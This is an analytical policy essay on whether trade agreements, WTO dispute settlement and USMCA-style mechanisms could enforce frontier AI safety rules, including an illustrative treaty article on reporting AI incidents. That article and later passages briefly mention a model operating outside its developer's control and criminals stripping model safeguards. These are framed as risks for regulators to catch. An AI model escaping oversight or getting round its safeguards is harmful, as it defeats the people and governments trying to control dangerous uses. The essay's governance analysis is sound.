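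The European Parliament gave the idea its broadest political support on 20 May 2026, when members adopted a resolution on AI and trade by 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, led the work, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*. Two months earlier, he had told a parliamentary conference on the WTO that AI was changing where trade creates value and who captures it (Benifei, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*). The resolution also starts from AI's commercial effects. It does not bind the European Commission, which negotiates trade agreements for the EU, but the Commission has some reason to listen because these agreements generally need the Parliament's consent.

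The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) calls for a WTO working group on AI, where governments would discuss their regulations and share knowledge. The group would make no rules, but American and Chinese officials would both be entitled to attend. Parliament also wants all future digital trade chapters and agreements to include provisions on regulatory cooperation on AI. It wants these agreements to preserve the technical access that regulators need to enforce the AI Act, and to let independent researchers and civil society see source code and algorithms.

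The European Parliament strongly supports AI clauses in trade agreements, but it did not suggest using them to set minimum protections against the gravest AI risks. It wants the Commission to pursue this "global minimum floor of protections" notably through the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's framework on AI ethics. None of the three is part of trade policy, and none can bind a state. Members may have chosen them simply because governments already discuss AI risk there, and "notably" leaves room for other venues. Members also want a coalition of like-minded partners to go beyond the floor by adopting higher safety standards faster and investing together in testing.

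### How the proposals match the five tasks

| Proposal | Standards | Information and incidents | Checking compliance | Limits on development or release | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltzer | Standards duty for AI services; common risk framework | Binding disclosure under the G7 code | Recognition of foreign audits | None | Binding commitments |
| Li and Tanita | Coordinated standards | Notice of new AI rules | None | None | Dispute settlement |
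| Kushe and Mugdha | Shared definitions; technical annexes | Notice of safety incidents | Audit logs; joint audits | None | Timetable for binding duties; committee |
| Global Shield Australia | Common principles | Training in incident response | Access to models for testing | Laws on high-risk AI, with content left to each party | Binding duty to regulate |
| Sutthivana and colleagues | Help in aligning rules | Database of agreement texts | None | None | None |
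| European Parliament | International standards; cooperation clauses | WTO working group | Technical access for regulators | None | None for the cooperation clauses |

Standards are the most common subject of proposals, probably because trade officials already spend much of their time on them. Almost no proposals would limit AI development. Even the duty to regulate high-risk AI would let each government decide whether to restrict a model at all. No proposal in the table includes a computing threshold, a licence for large training runs or a power to pause them. Separate proposals to bar AI imports from countries without certified safety rules would go further, but they use trade as a penalty and leave the safety rules to another body.

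A duty to report AI incidents is more realistic to include in a trade agreement, because governments would not have to agree on which models are too dangerous to build and similar arrangements exist for other emergencies. The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework's supply chain agreement, in force since February 2024, set up a crisis response network, and its members have practised using simulations. Global Shield Australia wants Australia's agreements to include contact points and notification procedures so that officials don't lose time in a crisis finding the right person to call.

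### A model article on AI incidents

The article below illustrates how negotiators could turn the request for incident notices into a binding duty. It does not come from any treaty or proposal.

> **Illustration: Notification of serious AI incidents**
>
> 1. A "serious AI incident" is an event in which a general-purpose AI model (a) gives a person substantial help in making or using a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; (b) carries out or substantially assists a cyberattack that interrupts an essential service; or (c) operates outside its developer's control for more than one hour. The theft of the weights of a model capable of (a) or (b) is also a serious AI incident.
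>
> 2. Each Party shall require every company that develops or supplies a general-purpose AI model in its territory to report a serious AI incident involving that model to a national authority within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that the incident has occurred.
>
> 3. The Party shall notify the contact points of all other Parties within 72 hours of receiving the report or otherwise learning of the incident. The notice shall state what happened, which model was involved and what the Party has done in response. The Party shall send a fuller account within 60 days.
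>
> 4. Each Party shall designate a contact point within its authority for AI safety or cybersecurity. The contact point shall operate at all hours.
>
> 5. A Party that receives a notice shall keep it confidential and use it only to prevent or respond to harm from AI. It may warn a developer whose model may have the same weakness, without naming the company that reported. The notifying Party may omit trade secrets and details that would help someone repeat the incident, but shall still give notice.
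>
> 6. The dispute settlement chapter applies to this Article. The joint committee may amend paragraph 1.

Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals have used its model to shut down a hospital's computers. It has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to report this to its government. If it reports right at the deadline, the government has until 9 a.m. on Friday to notify the other governments. A government that waits until Saturday has broken the agreement, and a panel could establish this from the dates on the developer's report and the government's notification. A best-endeavours clause on sharing information would not set a time after which silence became a breach.

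The trigger in paragraph 1 is the hardest part to draft. "AI safety incident" could mean anything from a chatbot that insults a customer to the theft of a model that can design weapons, and governments would soon disagree about what they had promised to report. The narrower definition still leaves room for argument over what counts as "substantial" help. It also leaves out near misses, such as a trick that strips a model's safeguards but that nobody has yet used to cause harm. Those warnings can be very valuable, but a duty to report every failed safeguard could bury the urgent notices, so the parties might want a voluntary channel for them. Since AI's abilities will change, paragraph 6 lets a committee update the definitions, an idea taken from Kushe and Mugdha.

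If the deadline ran from when the government learned of an incident, a government could avoid the duty by never asking its companies. Paragraph 2 therefore makes companies report first. Even this would fail if a company did not monitor how people use its model, because it might never have reasonable grounds to believe an incident had occurred. The parties would therefore also need domestic rules on monitoring.

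A trade committee that meets once a year cannot act on a warning about an attack in progress, so the contact point should be staffed by officials who can judge the warning and alert developers within hours. Trade officials would become involved later, if one party complained that another had missed a deadline.

The confidentiality rule protects the reporting company from foreign rivals and keeps working attack methods from spreading. Without the rule, companies would have a strong incentive to describe incidents as vaguely as possible. But the duty to notify would mean little if a government could withhold any information it liked, so paragraph 5 lets it omit details but still requires it to give notice.

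Two smaller countries could use the article even if the United States stayed out, since paragraph 2 covers foreign companies that supply models in their territory. But they would not be told about a model that an American developer had built and kept for its own use. Security exceptions would be another problem, because trade agreements commonly let a state withhold information when it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the government concerned would probably invoke that exception, and the other parties would not be informed under the article of one of the incidents they most needed to know about.

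## Could dispute settlement enforce a safety promise?

Dispute settlement could probably enforce AI safety promises whose breach can be proved from documents, such as a duty to pass a law or to send a notice within 72 hours. It is much less suited to promises about what a developer does inside its data centre. Trade disputes take years, the penalties come after the harm, and the WTO has had no working appeal court since 2019. Governments had little success using trade agreements to enforce another non-commercial promise, the protection of workers' rights, until the United States and Mexico agreed on a faster procedure aimed at individual factories.

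### The stages of a trade dispute

A WTO dispute starts with formal consultations. If they fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, usually of three trade specialists. The other government can block the first request but not the second. Brazil, for example, is challenging extra US duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. The two governments held consultations on 25 September 2026, and the United States objected to Brazil's first panel request on 24 November, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

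| Stage | What happens | Time under WTO rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments try to settle | 60 days |
| Panel | Panellists hear both sides and rule | Six months as a rule, nine at most |
| Appeal | Judges review the panel's legal reasoning | 60 to 90 days |
| Compliance | The loser changes its law or practice | Up to about 15 months |
| Retaliation | Arbitrators set the amount if the loser objects to it | 60 days |

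A dispute that went through every stage within these limits would last nearly three years, and many take longer. Indonesia requested consultations in December 2019 over EU limits on counting palm-oil biofuel towards renewable energy targets. *EU statements as delivered at the regular DSB meeting* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), records that Indonesia was still seeking permission to retaliate in the spring of 2026 and that the EU was formally objecting. The United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus in 2004 and won the right to retaliate in 2019.

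Free trade agreements mostly follow the same sequence, but without the appeal. Governments seldom use these procedures, and there is no public record of one government taking another to a panel over an AI clause.

### Appeals to an empty court

The WTO's Appellate Body should have seven judges and needs three to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments as the judges' terms ran out, and since 11 December 2019 there have been too few. At the November 2026 meeting Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again. It complains that the judges created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. A vague promise of "safe" AI would invite the same complaint, because panellists would have to decide for themselves what the word required.

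The vacancies matter because a panel's ruling has no legal effect until WTO members adopt it, which they cannot do while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore appeal to the vacant Appellate Body and leave the case there indefinitely. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act in a case brought by China.

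Some WTO members have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants as of March 2026, counting the EU as one. They include China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore, but not the United States, India or South Korea. In October 2025 the arrangement covered 59.5 per cent of world trade, according to MLex's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025).

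WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* explains the appeal procedure. A party that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work shortly before it circulates the final report, and then has 20 days to file. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten must issue an award within 90 days of the filing. The award binds both sides without a vote of the members, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it. The second award came in a patent dispute between the EU and China. The EU requested consultations in February 2022 and the arbitrators ruled in July 2025, so the case took almost three and a half years even with a working appeal.

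If the WTO had a rule on AI safety, the EU could obtain a final ruling against China, but it could obtain one against the United States only if the United States chose not to appeal. The EU has changed its law so that it can retaliate when an opponent appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, and Brazil has done the same. Retaliation might still put pressure on the United States, though the WTO would not have authorised it.

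WTO members do not seem close to repairing the dispute settlement system. They held information sessions on it in the autumn of 2026, and one option they discussed was making panel reports final. The broader reform talks that ministers outlined in March concern decision-making, development and fair competition, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*.

### Do the AI clauses fall under dispute settlement?

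The existing AI clauses are in free trade agreements and digital economy agreements, which have their own dispute panels, so the WTO deadlock does not affect them directly. Each agreement's list of exclusions determines whether a panel may hear a complaint about AI.

The DEPA excludes four articles from its dispute procedure: those on equal treatment of digital products, products that use encryption, data flows, and the location of computing facilities. The AI article is not excluded, so a party could take a complaint about it to arbitration. The excluded articles contain some of the firmest commitments in the text, while much of what remains open to arbitration is soft. The DEPA's three founders had already made those firm commitments in the much larger Trans-Pacific agreement.

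Singapore's digital agreements with Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea amend older free trade agreements, so a complaint about their AI clauses would depend on the older treaty's dispute chapter and any exclusions in the new text. Negotiators sometimes exclude whole subjects. In the Trans-Pacific agreement, for example, no party can bring a dispute over the chapters on competition policy or regulatory coherence (how governments make rules). Even a firmly worded AI safety clause would be unenforceable in such a chapter.

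Even where a panel has jurisdiction, a breach of a best-endeavours clause is hard to prove, because the complaining government has to show that the other side did not try. For example, in its 2011 trade agreement with the EU, South Korea promised "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the core conventions of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for workers' rights. By 2018 it had still not ratified four of the eight, and the EU opened a dispute. The panel ruled in January 2021 that South Korea had to do more than take minimal steps but did not have to use every available means, and that its slow progress was enough to comply.

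The same panel found that South Korea had broken a firmer promise on freedom of association, because its law defined workers and unions too narrowly. South Korea's parliament approved three of the four missing conventions a month later. The government had sent them to parliament before the ruling, so the dispute probably added pressure without being the only cause. Under the panel's standard for "efforts", only a DEPA party that did practically nothing about AI would risk a ruling against it, and it could end the dispute by publishing some guidance.

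### Nine years over Guatemala

The first labour complaint to go to a panel under a trade agreement concerned Guatemala. In April 2008 American and Guatemalan unions told the US government that Guatemala was letting employers dismiss union members and ignore court orders to take them back. Under its free trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic, the United States requested consultations in July 2010 and a panel in August 2011. It later suspended the case while Guatemala worked on an 18-point plan to enforce its labour law. The panel's final report came in June 2017, nine years after the unions' complaint.

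The United States lost, although it proved much of what the unions had alleged. The panel accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders at eight workplaces, which harmed 74 workers. But the agreement prohibited a failure to enforce labour law only if it was "sustained or recurring" and occurred "in a manner affecting trade". The panel interpreted the trade condition to mean that the failure had to give an employer engaged in trade some competitive advantage. It found this proved for only one employer, which was not enough to show a recurring failure. If the United States had won and Guatemala had still not complied, Guatemala would have faced a fine of at most about $15 million a year, paid into a fund for labour improvements.

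An AI clause with this wording would be nearly useless against catastrophic risk. If a government promised to enforce its law on testing frontier models but then let one company publish an untested model that could help someone make a biological weapon, that single release would not be a recurring failure, however grave the result. The complaining government would also have to show that skipping the test gave the company a trade advantage, which would be difficult if the company gave the model away.

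Better drafting can solve part of this problem. Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026) explains that under the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), a panel presumes that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade or investment unless the accused government proves otherwise. The general labour chapter still requires a "sustained or recurring" course of conduct. An AI clause could cover a single serious failure, whether or not it affected trade or investment.

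### A faster procedure for single factories

The USMCA also created the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, which deals with one workplace at a time. The United States can invoke it when it believes workers at a Mexican factory, mine or service company are losing their right to organise or bargain collectively. Mexico has ten days to answer, as in a recent case about a car parts plant (Martinez, 2026, *Mexico Gets 10 Days to Answer US Labour Case in Puebla*). If Mexico agrees to a review, it has 45 days from the request to investigate and try to fix the problem. If the governments still disagree, a panel of labour experts can ask to inspect the site before ruling. The penalties apply to the workplace's own goods or services and can include the loss of low tariffs. Repeat offenders can lose access to the US market.

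Trade agreements can create some pressure before anyone has proved a violation. On 10 September 2026 a Mexican union complained about Carolina Performance Fabrics, which makes textiles for cars. About a month later the US government asked Mexico for a review and told its Treasury to hold back the final calculation of duties on the factory's goods, according to IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights* (2026). The goods could still enter the United States, but their importers no longer knew how much duty they would finally owe.

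The United States has used the mechanism about 40 times, according to the Congressional Research Service, and six of those cases involved a panel. Mexico's labour ministry counts 52 cases up to 12 November 2026, but that total may include requests from Canada, which has a separate mechanism with Mexico. La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026) cites the ministry as saying that it had finished 49 investigations and found no sign of a violation in 14 of them, and that 33 of the 52 cases were over.

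Many workers have made concrete gains. At Corporación de Occidente, in Jalisco, the company agreed to offer seven people their jobs back and to reinstate or compensate five others, although the ministry had found no proof of anti-union dismissals. El Economista's *Concluye plan de reparación en 4 de 52 casos del T-MEC* (2026) counts that case among only four in which the ministry has reported a completed repair plan. The ministry objects that cases can also end without a plan, for example because the investigators found nothing wrong or the governments agreed on other steps. The figure of four is therefore a poor measure of how often the mechanism succeeds. USTR's *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026) describes how the United States closed a case at the car parts maker Yazaki in August 2026 after the company, among other steps, issued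 a statement of neutrality towards unions and adopted a policy on minority unions.

The mechanism has become slower as governments have used it more. The first two cases, in 2021, took 62 and 133 days, and the 2022 cases took 6 to 87 days. Some 2024 cases took as long as 580 days, according to El Economista's *Mecanismo Laboral del T-MEC triplica sus tiempos y acumula récord histórico* (2026), and two others from that year were still before panels in September 2026. Even these slow cases have moved much faster than the Guatemala case, but they have taken far longer than the few months that the treaty's deadlines suggest.

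Panels have also been unpredictable for the United States. It lost the first decision, over the San Martín mine, in April 2024 (Kagan 2024, *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision*). It won for the second time in March 2026, in a dispute over the Camino Rojo mine, according to the website Legis1.

Labour groups like the idea of the mechanism more than how it has worked recently. Unions from all three countries complained in September 2026 of "flawed investigations" and long delays by panels, in Maquila Solidarity Network's *Improved protections for labour rights must be included in the trade negotiations*. Mexican employers and union leaders want stricter rules of evidence and more legal certainty, according to El Economista's *Patrones y sindicatos urgen una revisión trilateral para el Mecanismo Laboral* (2026). American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review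 of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* quotes Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers as saying that the mechanism has helped in some places but has not changed conditions for the Mexican working class as a whole.

A case can also end with the workplace closing. The Department of Labor's *Labor Rights USMCA Cases* lists two successive requests for review of one car parts plant in Piedras Negras. The United States announced its support for the outcome of the first in September 2022 but asked for another review four months later. It agreed to a remediation plan in March 2023 and commented on the plant's closure that October.

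The mechanism's future depends on the trade agreement that contains it, so a safety promise in such a treaty could lapse because of a quarrel unrelated to AI. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA, which will expire in 2036 unless the three countries agree otherwise, according to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026). Mexico and Canada had wanted another 16 years. The agreement now faces a review every year, and in the meantime the United States charges a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026).

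### Trade remedies and irreversible harm

A government that loses a WTO dispute has to bring its conduct into line, usually by a deadline, but owes nothing for the damage it did before then. This is tolerable when the breach is a tariff, since the exporter can start selling again once the tariff is removed. If a government breaks a promise to prevent the publication of a dangerous model's weights, it can comply three years later by passing a better law, but copies of the model will remain on computers around the world.

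If the loser refuses to comply, arbitrators limit retaliation to the value of the trade the winner is losing, which can be very little. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda complained about US restrictions on online gambling. It later asked to withdraw benefits worth $3.4 billion a year, but the arbitrators allowed only $21 million. A country that suffered billions of dollars of damage from a cyberattack because another government neglected its AI rules might have lost no exports, so it could have no right to retaliate under the WTO formula.

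A penalty that comes after the harm can still deter, as criminal sentences do. A government that expected heavy tariffs might supervise its developers more closely. But it would weigh a distant and uncertain tariff against the immediate gains from a more capable model. If it believed that model would decide a military or economic contest, even a large penalty might not deter it. Deterrence seems more plausible for routine duties, such as maintaining an inspectorate or filing incident notices, where a government would gain little by breaking its promise.

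The link between penalties and lost trade is easier to change than the timing. The rapid-response mechanism bases its penalties on the severity of the violation, so the United States does not have to calculate how many sales American factories lost. An AI agreement could do the same, or set a fixed fine for each missed notice. Large states might resist an open-ended formula because they could have to pay the penalties themselves.

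### Who would have the evidence?

A complaining government has to present evidence before the other government has much to rebut. A WTO panel can ask either government for information and may draw an unfavourable conclusion from a refusal. It cannot search a building or force a company to hand over its records.

Evidence is relatively easy to find in labour cases, because the people harmed know about the violation and have a reason to complain. Even so, in the Guatemala case the United States blacked out the names of workers who feared reprisals, and Guatemala objected that it could not properly answer anonymous statements. A secret training run may harm no one until someone uses the model. The likely witnesses are a few employees, whose contracts may forbid them to speak, and in a government project secrecy laws might also forbid it.

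The history of arms control suggests that outsiders do miss secret programmes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements to draw lessons for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union built weapons in secret until defectors revealed the programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors, but an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors confirmed the violations afterwards.

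Wasil and colleagues conclude that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification. They also describe why states resist it, noting that the United States rejected a proposed method for checking compliance with the bioweapons treaty partly to protect companies' proprietary information. AI developers would object for the same reason, and more strongly if an inspector could copy a model's weights. The International Atomic Energy Agency establishes facts and leaves sanctions to the UN Security Council. A trade panel could similarly rely on a technical inspectorate's findings. The panellists would then not need to know how to test a model, but another treaty or institution would have to provide the inspectors.

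### Could inspectors visit a data centre?

The rapid-response mechanism is the best reply to these objections. A data centre has a fixed location, like a factory, and the mechanism already covers some services. An AI version could let a developer's employee or a government safety institute file a complaint. The host government would have ten days to answer and 45 to investigate, and an expert panel could then ask to examine the chips, the training records and the model's test results. Because each complaint would concern one company, the other government would not have to prove a national pattern, which is where the Guatemala case failed.

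Such a procedure would work only if the agreement defined what counts as a violation. Mexico had rewritten its labour law in detail, and the USMCA specified much of what that law had to contain, so investigators could check whether a company had dismissed an organiser or interfered in a union vote. Few governments have comparable law on frontier models. The agreement would need a definite rule, such as requiring a licence for every training run above a given size, rather than a general commitment to "safe and responsible" development.

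Enforcing a safety promise this way would also need money and political support. Bown (2024), in *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement*, traces the mechanism to an unusual political moment in both countries and describes the considerable staff and funds they committed to it. The US Congress set aside $180 million over four years to help Mexico carry out its labour reforms, and $30 million over eight years for monitoring, including labour attachés in Mexico. AI inspectors would be scarcer than labour inspectors, and the companies they inspected could pay them far more.

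The largest obstacle is getting the countries with the leading AI developers to accept inspections. The USMCA's rapid response labour mechanism can legally be used against an American workplace only if that workplace is already under an enforced order of the US labour board, and Mexico has never invoked it. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) describes the mechanism as applying to Mexico alone. Mexico agreed to these terms because it depends heavily on the US market. With frontier AI, the more powerful countries would be the ones inspected, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and a smaller country has little to offer either of them in return for access to their laboratories. Even equal powers can stop cooperating. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted US inspections under the New START nuclear treaty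 in 2022 and suspended its participation the following year.

Inspections might more realistically begin at the data centres that American or Chinese companies use in third countries. The host government could agree to them in return for investment or trade benefits, much as Mexico did. But a developer that disliked the terms could train its models at home, and the inspectors would then see only the work it was willing to show them.

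Early pressure may be the feature most worth copying. If the importing government could suspend new sales of a model from the day it requested an inspection, the developer would have a reason to cooperate within weeks, long before a panel ruled. This would put some pressure on a company that sells its model abroad, but almost none on a developer training a model for its own use or for its government.

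## Would trade rules let a country inspect or block a dangerous model?

Trade rules would probably let a country inspect or block a dangerous model if it drafted its law carefully and held its own developers to the same standard. WTO rules let governments restrict trade to protect life and public order, and in the leading case about an online service, the judges accepted that even a ban could be necessary. Inspection would be harder to defend than blocking because several recent trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a company's source code before it can sell in their market.

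Suppose a country requires an approved laboratory to test every very capable AI model before release. The laboratory checks whether the model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and the regulator blocks any model that fails. Developers must also give the regulator access to their source code and weights. A foreign company runs such a model in a data centre in its own country and sells access over the internet. It refuses to give the regulator access to its code, so the regulator blocks the service, and the company's government complains that the law breaks trade rules.

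### Is a model a good or a service?

WTO members negotiated separate agreements on goods and services in 1994 and gave each its own council. Under the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the TBT Agreement, on technical barriers to trade, covers "all products, including industrial and agricultural products", and an annex excludes services.

Online access looks like a service, so the TBT Agreement would probably not protect the foreign company. But the law covers every very capable model, including one inside an imported robot. Since a 1997 case about Canadian rules on magazines, WTO judges have accepted that the goods rules and the services rules can apply to different aspects of the same law, so the complaining government would probably invoke both. It is unclear which rules apply to a model that customers download, because WTO members have never agreed whether a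 file sent over the internet is a good or a service.

Ko (2026), in *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act*, examines what the TBT Agreement would require of a law like this one. Ko, an official in South Korea's trade ministry writing in a personal capacity, focuses on conformity assessment. A government's tests may be no stricter than necessary to give it adequate confidence that a product complies. In a dispute over Russian checks on railway equipment, a panel held that how strict the tests should be depends on how dangerous a non-compliant product would be. A regulator could therefore justify much stricter tests for a model that might help someone make a pathogen than for one that sorts photographs.

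Ko sees a harder problem in the assumption that a product stays the same after its test, because developers constantly update their models. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance. A certificate would soon prove little if the regulator in the example let most updates through, but demanding a full test after every minor update might exceed what adequate confidence requires. A sensible compromise would be to repeat the test when an update makes the model measurably more capable or loosens its safeguards.

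Access to the weights raises another objection under the TBT Agreement. The AI Act lets a certifying body examine a trained model, including its weights, where the assessment requires it. Ko thinks this could conflict with the duty to protect commercial secrets in conformity assessment, and could also be stricter than needed for adequate confidence that a model complies, since governments have not agreed how much information the assessment needs. The objection about secrets seems weaker than the one about strictness, because the agreement requires a government to keep the information confidential but doesn't forbid asking for it. Inspectors could examine the weights on the developer's own computers without taking a copy.

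One advantage of the law under the TBT Agreement is that its test concerns what a model can do, which is fairly clearly a characteristic of the product. A rule requiring a licence for large training runs would instead concern production, and WTO members have long disagreed about production rules that leave no trace in the finished product. In a dispute over EU restrictions on seal products, the judges required a sufficient link between the production method and the product's characteristics. A limit on training could probably meet that requirement, because more computation tends to produce a more capable model, but the government would have to argue this.

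Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, concludes that the AI Act is difficult to judge under WTO rules because they are poorly suited to AI. The uncertainty over whether AI is a good or a service supports that view. The classification affects which committee hears a complaint and which commitments apply, but a government can invoke the protection of life or health under either the goods or the services agreement.

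### When a ban counts as a quota

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would be the main agreement governing the foreign company's online service. Many of a country's duties under GATS depend on which markets it promised to open. In the 1990s, many WTO members opened their markets for computer services, often including services supplied from abroad. None of them listed frontier models, but a regulator could not safely rely on that, because the United States made a similar argument about gambling and lost.

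In that case, Antigua and Barbuda challenged three US federal laws against online betting. The United States said it had never meant to open its gambling market. But it had agreed to open "other recreational services", except sporting services, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that this category included gambling. In a later case, the Appellate Body held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings also covered music sold over the internet. A panel could similarly find that an old promise on data processing covers a service that answers questions with a language model.

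Once a country has fully opened a sector, it may not limit the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas" or cap the total output of the service. The United States had written "None" in the column for limits on foreign betting services, but its laws completely banned supplying them online. Although those laws contained no numbers, the WTO's judges held that prohibiting a service the country had promised to admit amounts to a "zero quota", so the ban broke the US promise.

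A safety test is different, because any number of companies may sell any number of models that pass. It regulates the quality of the service, while the market access rule is about quantity. The judges did not say exactly how to distinguish the two, and called it unnecessary to settle that in the abstract. A company whose model failed could argue that the test had reduced its quota to zero. That argument seems weak if other models pass, but it would be stronger if the test were so strict that none did, or if the law banned a whole class of models. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024), by Marta Soprana, finds a potential conflict of this sort between the AI Act's outright prohibitions and both WTO agreements.

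Many lawyers consider the zero-quota ruling a mistake. A comment by the American Society of International Law objects that the ruling turns a rule about how a service is supplied, such as a requirement to supply it face to face, into a quota because it excludes online suppliers. A rule that frontier models must run in domestic data centres, so that inspectors can visit, could fail for the same reason. *A Gambling Paradox*, an article by Donald Regan, argues that a ban that treats domestic and foreign companies alike is not a quota. If a future panel agreed, it would not need to ask whether such a ban on dangerous models was justified under the market access rule. But panels usually follow earlier Appellate Body rulings, so a government drafting a law now should expect to defend a ban.

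Even if a safety test did not count as a quota, other GATS duties would still apply. In a sector it has opened, a government must treat foreign companies no worse than similar domestic ones. Its licensing rules and technical standards should also be objective, transparent and no more burdensome than necessary. A published test with a fixed pass mark would meet these conditions more easily than a decision based on an official's general impression that a model was unsafe.

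### Is the law necessary?

If the law did break a market access promise, the government could invoke a general exception, which permits departures from trade rules for certain aims. The GATS exceptions include measures necessary to protect human life or health, and measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. The public order exception requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Protection against biological weapons would fit either the health or the public order exception. An attack on a bank's computers might kill nobody, so the government would probably rely on public order to justify measures against one.

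WTO judges decide whether a measure is necessary by considering how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They then ask whether the government could reasonably have protected people equally well with a less restrictive measure. In the gambling case, the United States feared that online betting would encourage organised crime, fraud and gambling by children. The panel thought the United States should have consulted Antigua before relying on the exception. The Appellate Body reversed that finding and held that the three federal laws were necessary. It reasoned that talks are not a real alternative to a law because their outcome is uncertain. A country that feared a foreign model would therefore not have to negotiate with the developer's government before blocking it.

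The complaining government in the example could propose better alternatives, such as having the regulator accept test reports from the developer or from an AI safety institute in the developer's country. The regulator could answer that a developer has an interest in passing its own model. Rejecting a competent foreign institute's results would be harder to defend, especially if the institute used the same methods as the regulator. The regulator might then have to accept those results or explain what the institute's tests missed.

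Testing after release is another alternative, and it is more plausible here than for a model with published weights, because the company in the example keeps the weights on its own computers and could withdraw the service if a danger emerged. A customer might still obtain instructions for a weapon before anyone noticed, so the regulator would have a case for testing hosted models before release as well. But the regulator should expect to explain why monitoring the service and shutting it down quickly would not be enough.

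The United States still lost the gambling case because the exception's opening paragraph, called the chapeau, also bars a government from applying a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries or disguises a restriction on trade. Another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States could not show that its prohibition applied equally to foreign and domestic companies in that business. That failure eventually gave Antigua its small right to retaliate.

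Treating equally dangerous models differently based on where they come from is probably the easiest way to lose a trade case over an otherwise sound AI law. A government might exempt a domestic developer because it supplies the army, or set the computing threshold just above the size of the largest domestic model. If the domestic model can do the same dangerous things, the government would look more interested in protecting an industry than in preventing an attack. A small country with no frontier developer has less to worry about, although another government might still complain if the regulator tested American models but exempted Chinese ones, or the reverse.

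EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, considers such exceptions too weak to rely on. It cites a review in which only 2 of 48 attempted defences under the WTO's goods and services agreements succeeded. This is a real warning, because a government that invokes an exception has to prove that it applies. But the count understates how useful the exceptions are. The US defence of its gambling laws failed even though the judges accepted that the laws were necessary, and the United States could have complied by ending the advantage for domestic horse racing, without opening its market to online betting. A similar ruling against a government that wants to stop dangerous models would be inconvenient but would leave the main protection in place.

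### Can a government assess a harm that has never happened?

Whether a measure is necessary depends on evidence, and no AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe. The WTO's most developed case law on uncertain dangers comes from its food safety agreement. That agreement requires governments to carry out risk assessments, a duty Meltzer would copy for AI. It does not apply to AI, but its case law gives a good idea of how trade judges might treat a risk that a government cannot measure from past accidents.

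The best-known case, *EC–Hormones*, concerned beef. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, had banned domestic and imported meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained, and the Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that a risk assessment must reasonably support the measure a government bases on it. The government need not have carried out the assessment itself, and it may rely on the views of a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected.

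Under the ruling, a government does not have to quantify the risk, and it may consider how people behave in practice as well as laboratory results. In the beef case, this included the possibility that farmers would misuse the hormones. An AI regulator could likewise consider that criminals strip safeguards from models and that customers ignore instructions. It could also rely on a minority view among AI researchers, but it would need a better reason for following that view than that it was alarming.

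The Europeans lost because their evidence was too general. Several studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but they did not examine the residues people would eat in meat from treated cattle. There was almost no evidence on one of the six hormones. The judges also refused to count purely theoretical uncertainty as a risk. Science can never prove that a substance will not harm anyone, so a government that could rely on that uncertainty could ban any substance.

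The frontier AI developers who added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 did so because they could not rule out the danger. That was a sensible precaution, but similar reasoning failed in the beef case. A stronger assessment would show that people with little training did better on relevant laboratory tasks when they used the model, that the safeguards were easy to remove, and that the remaining steps to a weapon were within reach of some groups. Such an assessment does not require a past attack, but it does require evidence about the particular kind of model the government wants to restrict.

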